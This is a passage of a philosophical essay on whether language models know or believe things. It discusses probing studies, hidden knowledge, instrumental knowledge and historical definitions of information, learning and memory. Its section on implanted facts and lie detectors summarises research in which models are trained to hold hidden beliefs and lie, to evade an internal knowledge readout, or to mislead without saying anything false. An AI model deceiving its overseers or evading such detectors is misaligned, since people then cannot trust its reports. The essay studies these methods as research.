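A probe should also work across subjects, so that one trained on cities works on plants or arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein call this *uniformity*, and they want it mainly because we could then use the probe on questions whose answers we do not know. Burns and colleagues found that their probes transferred between unrelated tasks. But Marks and Tegmark found that the pattern marking a statement as true could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against uniformity and add that better methods might find a more complicated pattern that works everywhere.

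The last standard, *use*, requires the model to rely on the state when it produces its answer. A probe cannot show this just by reading the state. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain rather than a newspaper. Researchers could find the state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, shift it towards false, and ask again. If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it used the state as a belief. Marks and Tegmark tried interventions of this kind on simple true-or-false questions, but contrast-consistent search includes no such test.

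These standards are for belief and would not be enough for knowledge. Herrmann and Levinstein eventually want to find false beliefs as well as true ones, for example to discover where a model makes consistent mistakes, and nobody can *know* something false. They also considered requiring that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training data, which is closer to the traditional justification condition, but chose accuracy because it is easier to test and explains success better. A lucky true belief could therefore meet all four standards. "Belief" is also the better word for a safety researcher, because if the vault's predictor wrongly forecast that the diamond would be safe, the owner would want to know.

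### Hidden factual knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, keep the word "knowledge" and give it a formula. Instead of judging a model by one answer, they look at how it ranks all the plausible answers. Let S(q, a) be a score for answer a to question q. We pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and count how often the correct one scores higher:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

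If K is 1, the model knows the fact perfectly according to that score. The full definition also averages K over every wording of the question.

The score can be external or internal. An external score uses only the probabilities the model gives to words, such as how likely it is to produce "Berlin", or to output "True" when asked whether "Berlin" is correct. An internal score can use the model's activations, and Gekhman and colleagues used a probe for this. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than any external score, by a margin too large to be due to chance.

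The study tested three small models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, product makers, musicians' record labels and book authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from each model, added the correct answer if it was missing, and had another language model mark each answer right or wrong.

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma's scores were:

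| Answer | Chance of producing it | Chance of calling it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Gemma would usually output "BMW", but the probe ranks both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, so by the definition Gemma internally knows the answer perfectly.

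The probe gave a higher average K than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average gap was 40% in relative terms, as it would be if K rose from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, which was fairly good at recognizing correct answers when shown them. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

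This is good evidence that the activations contain information that the models' answers do not reveal. The probe could hardly have supplied the facts itself, since it is a simple classifier and Gekhman and colleagues kept the tested facts out of its training data. But the comparison somewhat favors the probe, because it learned from about 2,000 other questions with marked answers, while the external scores had no such training. The definition also refers to *every* external score, and the study could try only three, so a better way of asking might reduce the gap.

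"Knows perfectly" is a generous description of the Volvo case. The probe's output is meant to be the probability that an answer is correct, and it gave "Volvo Buses" only 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080. The usual threshold of one half would have classed all six answers as wrong. This doesn't affect K, which depends only on the order of the scores. So under this definition, a model can have perfect knowledge of something it doesn't confidently represent as true. Radford's Albert, who thinks he is guessing in the history quiz, might be a human parallel, but unlike the model, he gives the right answers.

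The extreme cases also do badly on the standard of use. In the vault, the predictor needs the information about tampering to predict the video. When a model never produces the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, we have no comparable sign that it uses the information. It might, and researchers could test this by altering the pattern that the probe reads and checking whether the model's judgments of answers change. Until someone does this, it is safer to say that the activations contain enough information to rank the answers.

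Gekhman and colleagues still raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7% by letting the probe choose among the 1,000 sampled answers. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. They acknowledge that they used one wording per question and did not check related facts. Sampling so many answers took too much compute for them to test larger models.

### Implanted facts and lie detectors

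All these tests are hard to check because nobody knows independently what the model believes. Researchers can get around this by training a belief into a model and then looking for it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) examines how deeply language models believe facts implanted this way.

Depth is a useful idea because a model may repeat an implanted sentence without much else changing. Suppose a developer trains a model on invented news reports that Germany has moved its capital to Bonn. If the model names Bonn as the capital but still sends a traveler to Berlin for an appointment at a ministry that supposedly moved with the government, the belief is shallow. It is deeper if the model plans the trip to Bonn, can explain what the move meant for Berlin, and keeps its answer when a user objects. It would be deeper still if a probe trained on ordinary facts classified "Bonn is the capital of Germany"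 as true. These checks correspond to coherence, use and uniformity. Accuracy has to be tested on ordinary facts, because the implanted one is false.

Testing a lie detector requires a model that says the opposite of what it believes, so Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained hidden beliefs into 13 models. He confirmed the beliefs by reading the reasoning the models wrote before answering and by checking that the beliefs carried over to new tasks. He also tested the detectors on 31 models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, that were only prompted to lie. All four detectors did better on the more capable of these models. On the models with trained beliefs, the two probes and a detector based on word probabilities did much worse. Only a detector that read the written reasoning still did well, with an accuracy of 0.82 when lies and honest answers counted equally.

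Cooney points out that even that figure is partly an artifact, since he had selected models whose beliefs showed up in their written reasoning. A detector that reads the reasoning also gives limited help with the original problem, because the reasoning is itself something the model says. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe. His result is worrying for anyone relying on success with prompted lies, since a model prompted to lie in one conversation may differ internally from one whose training gave it something to conceal.

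Training can also make the probes less reliable. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to evade an internal readout of its knowledge, and recommends using such a readout as one signal among several in an audit. Even a working detector of false statements would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably mislead people without saying anything false. If the vault's reporter answered "The camera shows the diamond on its pedestal", the statement would be true, but the owner would wrongly believe the diamond was safe.

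### Reading off propositions

Most of these methods start with a sentence and test whether the model accepts it. A more ambitious aim would be to list what a model believes and wants without guessing the sentences first. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should interpret AI systems in terms of *propositional attitudes*, meaning attitudes such as belief, desire or subjective probability towards a proposition (for example, that it is hot outside). We mostly explain people this way, and he thinks we will probably explain AI systems this way too. He challenges researchers to build a *thought logging* system, which would record all of an AI system's relevant propositional attitudes over time.

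A thought log for the vault might include the entry "believes that the diamond is gone; wants the video to look normal", which would be all the vault's owner needed. A detailed diagram of the network might contain the same information but be useless to her. The proposal also distinguishes between attitudes to the same proposition that a probe for truth conflates, such as wanting the diamond to be safe and believing that it is safe.

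But a log needs propositions that match the system's own way of representing things, and there may not be any. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that attributes flu to viruses, questioned by people who attribute it to miasma, or bad air. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and someone asks whether there was miasma in the room. Christiano and colleagues would like the system to say yes if the guests had flu, because something real causes the pattern that people call miasma, and no if the guests had been poisoned. "Believes that there was miasma" would be a strange log entry for a system that has no such concept, though it might be the most helpful one for those readers. Translation is probably easier with diamonds, but someone still has to choose the translation, and a sufficiently flexible one could be used to attribute almost any belief to almost any network.

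### Whether the measures answer the charge

These measures partly answer the complaint that "knows" assumes what researchers should be showing. Contrast-consistent search is a good example because later tests raised problems with it. Burns and colleagues called what they had found latent knowledge. Other researchers could specify what a probe for knowledge should and should not respond to, then test the probe by adding "Banana" to the prompts. McDermott could not have run this kind of test on a routine that was merely named UNDERSTAND.

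These results do much less to show that models know things in the ordinary sense. We can replace "Gemma knows who makes the B58" with "a classifier trained on Gemma's activations ranks the right answers first" without leaving out any evidence. Gekhman and colleagues have defined a useful quantity and are entitled to call it knowledge, but that gives a critic who thinks knowing requires belief no reason to change their mind. If a single internal state met all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, calling it a belief would let us predict how the model would answer reworded questions, plan a journey and react to an objection, which no description of one probe's results would do. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model has such a state, and say that attributing beliefs to models would not be very helpful if none does. Searle would not accept that a model knows things even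 if it had such a state.

The vault's owner doesn't need to settle that dispute. She could say that the predictor has an internal feature that tracks whether the diamond is gone, and that it uses this feature to predict the video, and she would have the same reason to call the police. Describing the predictor in more human terms is shorter, but it can mislead her about what kind of problem she has. Gekhman and colleagues use "hidden" knowledge to mean information that the external scores fail to reveal, and nothing in their experiment suggests that Gemma was trying to conceal who makes the bus.

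## The chatbot and the garden in Okayama

Suppose a tourist asks a chatbot where Koraku-en is, and it correctly answers that the famous garden is in Okayama, Japan. The psychologist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul, both at Yale University, would say that the chatbot knows this, though perhaps not in the way a gardener there does. In *From task structures to world models* (Yildirim and Paul, 2023), they grant language models their own kind of knowledge, without trying to show that the models' internal states are like human beliefs. They then ask how much of the human kind of knowledge it can include.

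A system has what Yildirim and Paul call *instrumental knowledge* of a true proposition because of its abilities, in particular its ability to respond well to a wide range of questions and requests. They think this ability comes from working out the structure of tasks. Text on the internet contains many tasks that nobody labelled as such. The abbreviation "TL;DR" often signals a summary, for example, and some pages give the same sentence in two languages. A model that picks up which task a passage contains can predict the next word better. It might even learn to translate with hardly any knowledge of the physical world, by relying on how words and phrases correspond across languages.

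*Worldly knowledge* is more like what people have. Someone who knows that a ball balances more easily on a box than a box does on a ball draws on a sense of how objects move when pushed. Cognitive scientists call this a *world model*, a representation that keeps the structure of the real process, including what causes what. Under Yildirim and Paul's definition, a person has worldly knowledge of a proposition only if the proposition is about things in the real world and the person uses a world model to grasp it.

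Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It answered correctly ten times out of ten. When they replaced "ball" with "sphere" and "box" with "cube", it wrongly said eight times out of ten that balancing the cube on the sphere was easier. A person who pictured the objects would hardly notice the change. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 may have compared how plausible the phrases were as text, which works better for common phrases than for rare ones. We can learn little about current models from two questions put to a model from 2023, but the results show how a system could answer perfectly in the usual wording without using a world model.

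### From text to a model of the world

It isn't obvious how a system that learns only to predict text could acquire a world model, but Yildirim and Paul suggest that it might do so through compression. A network has too few weights to memorize all its training text, so it has to store the text's regularities more compactly. The rule for adding, for example, takes up much less room than a list of a million sums, and it also gives the answers to sums that are not on the list. Similarly, a compact way to predict what people write about falling objects might be to represent how objects fall. But there are many ways to compress the same text, and most need not involve anything like a world model. Yildirim and Paul admit that crediting language models with one takes "a leap of faith".

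They think the Othello network makes the leap more realistic, because it learned to represent the board from lists of moves. Similarly, Meta's researchers trained a model to fill gaps in protein sequences, and a simple decoder could use the model's activations to identify which parts of the folded protein touch one another.

Yildirim and Paul then give reasons not to expect too much. The Othello network trained on more than a million games from a tiny domain, and even the internet may not cover ordinary life that densely. Each square of the board also had its own token, whereas people write about boxes, liquids and streets without such a consistent code. A world model learned from prediction might also take a lot of computing to run.

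The evidence from ordinary text was weaker. Abdou and colleagues compared how similar pairs of colors are inside a language model with how similar they look to people, and found a correlation of roughly 0.2, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. When Patel and Pavlick gave models including GPT-3 a few examples from one part of the color range, such as reds, the models did better than chance on the rest. Yildirim and Paul expected larger models to do better, but they thought the weak correlation mattered. Color should be one of the easier cases, because three numbers are enough to place any color and people write about colors a lot.

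Yildirim and Paul conclude that language models probably have some worldly knowledge, in proportion to how much it helps with common training tasks. World models take a lot of computation, and a rough one is often good enough. Predicting whether a spilled liquid will run left or right takes much less detail than predicting its exact path. On this view, a language model should do well when a rough simulation is enough and worse when the answer depends on finer detail. The idea is plausible and testable, but their own example fits it badly. The question about the sphere and the cube needs no finer simulation than the question about the ball and the box, and GPT-4 still got it wrong.

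### The map and the abacus

Goddu, Noë and Thompson reject the whole project in *LLMs don't know anything*, a two-page letter to the journal that published Yildirim and Paul's article in 2024. They write that a map does not know the way home and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. The knowledge needed to make and use these tools belongs to the people who do so. The map is not ignorant either, because only something that could have known can be ignorant, and a map is a tool with no destination to reach. They deny that language models have knowledge of any kind, so crediting the models with their own kind of knowledge is no compromise.

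They answer Yildirim and Paul's remark about a leap of faith by saying that three leaps are necessary, all of them absurd:

- *A model of something could become the thing it models.* ChatGPT seems to write a first draft because its designers built it to seem like someone who writes. Its answers are true and relevant only by our lights.
- *Detecting statistical patterns and generating tokens could be an instrument for acquiring causal knowledge.* A program may link tokens in a way that reflects the truths of physics, but we recognize those truths and the program does not.
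- *A language model is an agent.* It performs our tasks and none of its own, and Goddu and colleagues add that it would be better to say that language models "do not really do anything at all".

The claim about moving from patterns to causes concerns what a system can learn, while the other two concern what sort of thing a language model is. The letter does not separate these two kinds of claim, but they need different evidence. A program might correctly predict what would happen if we cut any wire in a traffic light and still have no goals, and an animal might have many goals but misunderstand most of the causes around it.

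### Learning about causes from prediction

The letter illustrates the difference between prediction and causal understanding with colored lights on a wall, which repeat in the order green, yellow, red. Someone who watches for a while can predict that green comes after red, but they may not know that a traffic light outside makes the colors, or that they would not appear without it.

The example does show that the two capacities are different. A projector hidden in the room could produce the same sequence. Both explanations predict green next, so we can't find out which is right by watching, however long we do it. We could find out by closing the curtain. If the colors disappear, they were coming from outside.

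Goddu and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion, that no amount of prediction from any set of observations could support a grasp of "making" or "doing". They cite evidence from developmental psychology that people get their concept of cause from goal-directed actions, their own and other people's. They object to the term "instrumental knowledge" for the same reason. Psychologists normally use it for what an animal learns about the results of its own actions, such as a rat learning that pressing a lever brings food, and predicting the next token is not knowledge of that sort.

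But unlike the lights on the wall, a language model's training text comes from people who had closed curtains, cut wires, run drug trials and repaired engines, and who reported what happened. Representing what curtains do to light helps a model predict how the sentence "I closed the curtain and the lights on the wall" continues. People also learn about causes from reports, which is how most of us know that smoking causes cancer.

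Goddu and colleagues could reply that we understand such reports only because we have moved things around ourselves since infancy. That may be true of us, but studies of children cannot establish that every possible learner has to start the same way, so "no amount" is too strong. A more cautious claim, that predicting reports about causes is a poor way to learn about causes, could well be right.

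*Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023) gives some support to the cautious claim. It argues that language models are powerful means of passing on what people have already written, but that their training, unlike perception and causal inference, is not designed to find out the truth. It compares this with the way children often copy every detail of a complicated action, including details that don't affect the result. A child who has seen an adult tap a jar twice before unscrewing the lid may tap it twice too. Because the jar opens, the child can seem to understand how to open it, even if she doesn't know that the taps were unnecessary.

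We could ask a language model the same question by inventing devices that work in unfamiliar ways, describing how a person operated each one, and asking which steps the person could have skipped. If the model answered well for many devices, in various wordings, it would be hard to dismiss as a transmitter of old text. This would not prove that it had the concept of cause that Goddu and colleagues have in mind, but they would then have to say what else the concept involves.

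The letter also says little about how developers turn a text predictor into a chatbot. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of these debates, distinguish the *base model*, which is trained only on text, from the chatbot that developers make from it with further training on examples and human ratings. During this further training, the model's output affects the ratings, and the ratings change its later output. So it's no longer accurate to say that a chatbot has only ever guessed what comes next. This process is at least distantly similar to the rat and its lever, but the resemblance is limited. The result is a score for some text, not a change in a traffic light, and an animal is supposed to appreciate the connection between its action and the result. The training procedure alone doesn't show that the model does.

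### The model and the system around it

Many arguments about what "ChatGPT" knows leave unclear whether the name refers to the bare language model or to the system in which developers embed it. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, distinguishes the two and warns against careless use of "knows", "believes" and "thinks". Given the text "The garden Koraku-en is in the city of", the bare model may give "Okayama" a high probability. Strictly, this probability reflects how such sentences continue, and Shanahan does not count it as knowing where the garden is.

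A chatbot combines a language model with other software, which stores the conversation, chooses a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The chatbot may also search the web or run a program and add the result to the text. Shanahan wants people to keep reminding themselves how all this works. In the published version, Shanahan (2024) explains that anthropomorphism can lead users and developers to expect a system to match people on tasks where it can't.

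The distinction also matters for Yildirim and Paul, who changed their definition of instrumental knowledge. Their 2023 draft describes it as knowledge that consists in certain abilities, while the published article (Yildirim and Paul, 2024) describes it as "knowledge gained by using next-word generation as an instrument". An instrument normally has a separate user, as a hammer has a carpenter. If the bare model is just a device for generating the next word, it is hard to see what could be using it.

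The user could be the person at the keyboard, but then the person gains the knowledge, and Goddu and colleagues are right. It could also be the chatbot as a whole, which contains the model and puts its predictions to work. This fits the word "using" better, although the software around the model is mostly a simple loop, and nobody would credit that with knowing much. The chatbot would have to use the model as a person uses her memory, which is part of her. Perhaps the best reply for Yildirim and Paul is that a network can use some of its own parts this way, such as a representation of the task it is doing. But then the representation is the instrument, and the next word is what the network produces with it. The draft's wording avoids these difficulties and keeps everything the argument needs.

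This difficulty is about the word "instrument". It does not follow that a language model is only a word predictor. Millière and Buckner call that inference the *redescription fallacy*. They argue that it ignores the model's later training and, like Keller and Eisenmann, that we cannot learn everything a system does from its simple training objective. For example, language models use "are" and not "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", although "cabinet" is the nearest noun. When researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations, it got worse at choosing the right verb form. So the model was using grammatical information, which is missing from the description "predicts the next word". Shanahan himself says on his web page *Large Language Models* that he would not have expected training on such a simple objective to produce the ability to pick up a new pattern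 from a few examples.

In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) make the point more bluntly, accusing skeptics of moving from "X" to "just an X" without argument. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player, and a hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen but is also worth a hundred dollars.

Cappelen and Dever also consider a skeptic who adds that text prediction *fully explains* everything the system does. If "everything" includes understanding questions, they say, the skeptic has conceded that the system understands them. If it doesn't, the skeptic has assumed what was in dispute. They dismiss the skeptic too quickly, because a skeptic could describe the system's outputs neutrally, as strings of characters, and argue that we can explain all of them without mentioning understanding. Bennett's condition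 for explaining behavior by beliefs leaves room for this argument. But Cappelen and Dever are right that nobody has yet come close to carrying it out for a large language model.

### Our tasks and theirs

A language model stored on a disk does as little as a map in a drawer. It is harder to claim that a language model does nothing when it is part of a system that edits files and runs programs. In 2026, such systems could carry out long software tasks, such as porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. In this kind of work, the system rewrites a piece of code, runs the tests, reads the error message and changes the code again until the tests pass.

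That is doing something in the ordinary sense, but even a kettle does something when it boils water. Goddu and colleagues must therefore mean that the system performs no *actions*, or none for reasons of its own. They can say that people wanted Bun in Rust, people wrote the tests, and the port was our task from beginning to end. They could give the same reply however long the task was, so the reply can't be refuted, but it also gives us no information about what the system can do.

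Working on someone else's task does not usually stop a worker from knowing things. A contractor may port a client's program only for the fee, and we still say that she knows Rust. People breed and train guide dogs to serve their owners' purposes, yet a guide dog may well know the way home. The fact that something is our tool therefore does not by itself show that it lacks knowledge.

The difference between the dog and the map must lie elsewhere. Goddu and colleagues would presumably say that the dog and the contractor have lives in which things matter to them. Their letter describes human learning as making the differences "we need and want to make" as social, biological organisms. The dog wants to get home and will be hungry if it doesn't.

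This difference is real, and we can't credit the system with any such needs on the evidence of the port alone. But the letter doesn't explain why knowledge requires them. One possible reason comes from its remark that a model's outputs are true only by our lights. The argument would be that if nothing is at stake for a system, nothing counts as a mistake for it, and a thing that can't be mistaken can't know either. A failed test looks like a counterexample, because the system detects that the code didn't do what it was supposed to do and changes it. Goddu and colleagues can answer that people decided what the code was supposed to do. That's true, but the client also decided this for the contractor.

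Freire and colleagues offer the term *agentic tool*, which fits the port better than "map" or "agent." An agentic tool pursues specified goals with some independence, while people still set its objectives and limits. Someone who uses this term can accept that the system did the work without crediting it with intentions or responsibility. The term fits less well when a system takes steps that the people who set the task did not ask for and would have forbidden, because "our task" then no longer describes everything it did. We also still need a definition of knowledge to decide whether an agentic tool knows anything.

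### What it takes to "iknow"

Yildirim and Paul defended their proposal in a published response to the letter, and in January 2026 Paul gave a more exact definition. She uses a new verb, *iknow*, for instrumental knowledge. For a chatbot to iknow that Koraku-en is in Okayama, Koraku-en must be there, the chatbot must have the *instrumental belief* that it is, and the production must be reliable.

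These are necessary conditions. If one of them fails, the chatbot does not iknow where the garden is, but meeting all three is not a guarantee that it does. Some invented cases show what each condition excludes:

| What the chatbot does | Condition that fails |
|---|---|
| It tells every tourist that Koraku-en is in Kyoto | Truth |
| It mentions that the garden is in Okayama only in a story full of invented places | Instrumental belief, on most readings |
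| It picks a Japanese city at random and happens to pick Okayama | Reliable production |

The definition closely follows the traditional analysis of knowledge but replaces justification with reliability, as process reliabilism does. The new verb marks instrumental knowledge as a separate kind in Paul's taxonomy, so a chatbot can iknow something without knowing it as a person does. This is a sensible precaution against the suggestive definitions that worried Lipton and Steinhardt, because "iknow" is clearly not everyday English. However, the added "i" is a small change, and journalists may well drop it.

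The hardest part of the definition is instrumental belief. Some false outputs must count as instrumental beliefs, or the truth condition would exclude nothing. The answer from the chatbot that sends everyone to Kyoto is a good candidate. But if *every* false output counts, a chatbot believes each line of a fairy tale it writes on request. GPT-4 would have believed both that the ball goes more easily on the box and that the cube goes more easily on the sphere. The small models that changed their answers when a user insisted would have changed their beliefs during one conversation and changed them back in the next.

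So we need a rule for which outputs count. A natural rule is that the chatbot must give the statement as an answer, not as fiction or as a repetition of what the user said, and must stick to it when the question is reworded. This would exclude the fairy tale and probably the user's false claims. It would not fully settle the case of Koraku-en, because Tokyo has a garden called Koishikawa Korakuen. A chatbot that answers "Tokyo" when the question mentions a nearby baseball stadium may have no false belief about the garden in Okayama, because it may have taken the question to be about the one in Tokyo. To find out, someone has to check what the chatbot says next, for instance whether it describes the right pond. With such checks added, the rule resembles Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief, and the more of those standards an instrumental belief has to meet, the less it differs from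 an ordinary belief.

Reliability raises the generality problem again. GPT-4 was right ten times out of ten with the words "ball" and "box", but at most 12 times out of 20 across both wordings. Whether it produced the answer reliably, and so could iknow that a ball is easier to balance on a box, depends on whether we count the two wordings as the same question.

Paul excludes thermostats. Truth and reliability don't rule them out, because a good thermostat in a cold room is in the right state and gets into it reliably. So instrumental belief must be the condition that excludes it. Her article with Yildirim offers a possible basis for this, because it requires success at tasks across a wide range of domains, and a thermostat has one task. But a range can be more or less wide. A program that only translates is somewhere in between, and a search engine deals with a very wide range of questions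 by listing other people's pages. To exclude the search engine, we would have to add a requirement that the system work out the task and compose an answer, as Yildirim and Paul say language models do.

The exclusion also puts Paul in conflict with Dennett, whose account she objects to and who accepted the thermostat as a degenerate kind of believer. If an instrumental belief were just whatever makes a chatbot predictable from Dennett's intentional stance, there would be no sharp line between the chatbot and the thermostat, only a series of increasingly complex machines. Paul therefore needs an account of instrumental belief that depends on something besides the observer's success in predicting. The obvious candidate is how the system produces its answers, which researchers can study through probes and interventions on language models.

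She also charges the critics with using an anthropocentric standard, one that takes human beings as the measure. Taken literally, this is unfair to Goddu and colleagues, who in their letter grant instrumental knowledge in the psychologists' sense to "humans and other animals". They require a knower to be a living agent. But the charge does apply to their argument about causes, where they infer how anything must acquire the concept from how people do. Cappelen and Dever make a related complaint with a story about aliens with perfect recall, who notice that people can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago and conclude that people have no minds.

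An anthropocentric standard can still be right. Perhaps knowing requires a life in which things matter, and so far only animals have had one. Paul can avoid this dispute by pointing out that she has defined iknowing rather than knowing. Goddu and colleagues could then agree that the chatbot meets her truth condition and gives reliable answers about Koraku-en, since they already accept that a program's output can reflect the truth of a subject. They would object only to the word "belief". The two sides would then disagree less than the title of Goddu and colleagues' letter suggests, at least until someone claims that iknowing can develop into worldly knowledge. Yildirim and Paul think it can to some degree, and evidence could show that they are wrong.

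### Evidence for the garden

Cappelen and Dever hold that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and knowledge in the ordinary sense, so they want no special verb for it. They begin with simple observations, for example that ChatGPT understood a question and answered it. They argue that mental states come in connected networks, so a system that really answers questions must also have beliefs and goals.

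The argument then depends on whether the observations are right. Cappelen and Dever think these observations differ from what people said about ELIZA, because the impression of talking to someone disappears quickly with ELIZA and persists with a current chatbot. Freire and colleagues doubt that this difference helps, because a chatbot's accuracy can decline in long conversations, and even one that stayed consistent might just produce a stronger version of the same illusion.

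Critics often answer such views by naming something that language models lack. One version says that knowing requires justification and that ChatGPT has none, so it can't know what it says. Cappelen and Dever reply that language models have evidence, which justifies their beliefs. They also describe a way to reverse such arguments, which they call "ponens-ing a tollens". Someone who accepts that knowing requires justification can argue that ChatGPT does know where Koraku-en is, so it must have whatever justification knowing requires. Both arguments are valid. Which one to prefer depends on whether we are more confident that ChatGPT knows or that it lacks justification, and people who disagree about machine knowledge will disagree about that.

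A chatbot that searches the web may have the garden's own page in its input when it answers "Okayama". Without a search, its nearest thing to evidence is its training text, which probably mentioned the garden's location many times. Most people who have never been to Okayama are in a similar position. They read somewhere that the garden is there and have long forgotten the source. If such evidence is good enough for them, a critic needs to explain why it is not good enough for the chatbot.

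There is one, but it counts only against some chatbots. Having evidence is not enough for knowledge if the belief does not depend on it, or if the believer would accept any evidence at all. We could test for both by changing the page the chatbot finds. If the altered page came from the city's official website and said the garden had moved its entrance, the chatbot should send the tourist to the new entrance. If the page was an anonymous post saying the whole garden had moved to Osaka, the chatbot should still say "Okayama" and perhaps mention that the post is probably a joke. The small models that gave up correct answers because a user appealed to an authority would do badly on the second test, since they had evidence in the same sense as any other language model but did not weigh it against what the user said.

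## Who should write the definition

Computer scientists wrote most of the definitions of machine knowledge considered so far. Newell presented his in a presidential address to his profession, and Halpern and Moses needed theirs for proofs about networks. Paul, a philosopher, revised the concept of knowledge and coined the verb "iknow" for it. None of them sought the other discipline's approval. A critic may still think that AI researchers should not define a word that everyone uses, and some people who build AI systems think a definition would not help them. Scientists have defined other everyday words before, so we can look at what those definitions achieved and what problems they caused.

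### Information, learning and memory

In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published a theory of how to reproduce in one place a message selected in another. His measure of information depends on how many messages the sender could have selected. A choice among eight equally likely messages carries three bits of information, whether they are orders to an army or nonsense syllables. *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction* warns against confusing this special sense of "information" with meaning, since a meaningful message and pure nonsense can be equivalent in the theory.

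Engineers could use this definition to calculate how much a noisy line can carry, and they lost nothing by ignoring meaning. The problems arose in other fields. By 1953 a bibliography of information theory had some 800 entries, and people went on to apply the theory to everything from economics to birdsong. Shannon (1956), in *The Bandwagon*, complained that the theory had become a scientific fashion. He thought many of its concepts would prove useful elsewhere, but that this was "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain". For example, the claim that people sometimes act like an ideal decoder has to be tested by experiment in many different situations.

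The name "information theory" was part of the problem. *TMI*, a chapter of the Shannon biography *A Mind at Play*, quotes Robert Fano, who also worked on the theory, as saying that neither he nor Shannon liked the term. The theory is about the *transmission* of information, and Fano said lots of people didn't understand this. A plainer name, "communication theory", was also in use when *Fortune* magazine introduced the theory to the public in 1953. The chapter says that Shannon's editorial and others like it had the intended effect, but he wrote his eight years after he published the theory.

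The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined learning in his textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) without mentioning minds. A program learns from experience E, with respect to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at the tasks in T, as measured by P, improves with E. For a program that learns checkers, T is playing checkers, P is the percentage of games it wins, and E is the practice games it plays against itself. Mitchell points out that an ordinary database also fits the definition, because it answers queries better after users update its entries. He accepts this because he wants to define a class of programs, not to analyze the English word "learning".

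His definition leaves out Melanie Mitchell's expectation that a learner can apply what it has learned in different contexts. A program could become unbeatable at checkers and still be hopeless on a slightly larger board. But the omission is easy to spot, because anyone who uses the definition has to name T. An author who reports that a program learned to play on an eight-by-eight board has made no claim about ten-by-ten boards.

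Psychologists who study animals have faced a problem closer to that of machine knowledge. Episodic memory is memory of a particular event in one's own past, such as yesterday's lunch, and in people it usually comes with a sense of reliving the event. We can ask people about that sense, but we can't ask birds. Clayton and Dickinson (1998), in *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays*, instead used a behavioral criterion, testing whether scrub jays, which bury food and dig it up later, remember what they buried, where and how long ago.

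The jays like fresh wax worms better than peanuts, but worms rot. During training, one group of birds learned to avoid worms that had been in the ground for 124 hours. In the test, the birds could at first bury only one kind of food, on one side of a tray of sand. Five days later they could bury the other kind on the other side, and four hours after that they could search the whole tray. *Does Episodic Memory Make Animals Mental Time Travelers?*, an article on a Springer Nature website, gives both outcomes:

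| Buried first | Buried five days later | Age of the worms at the search | Where the jays searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worms | Peanuts | 124 hours | Among the peanuts |
| Peanuts | Worms | 4 hours | Among the worms |

WFIU, a public radio station, explains that the birds could not have found the right side by smell, because the experimenters had replaced the buried food with sand. The trained birds presumably had not forgotten whatever they buried first either, though the table alone does not rule that out. The control birds, which had always found fresh worms however late they looked, searched for worms whichever food they had buried first, so they had not forgotten the older store.

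Other scientists can see from the suffix in "episodic-like" that the birds met a behavioral criterion and that nobody has shown they relive anything. Clayton and Dickinson, who designed the test, also talked to Endel Tulving, the psychologist who had introduced the concept of episodic memory, and thanked him for his comments on their manuscript. The drawback of a qualified term is that other writers drop the qualification, as the title of the article on the Springer Nature website does.

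### What AI researchers are in a position to do

AI researchers made claims about machine knowledge long before there were chatbots. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) collects some of them. Tam wrote in 1991 that a network's weights constitute "what the network knows", and Huang and colleagues wrote in 2019 that robots "must know how to be gentle" with fragile objects. The obvious person to ask what such a sentence means is the researcher who wrote it, since a philosopher would have to guess.

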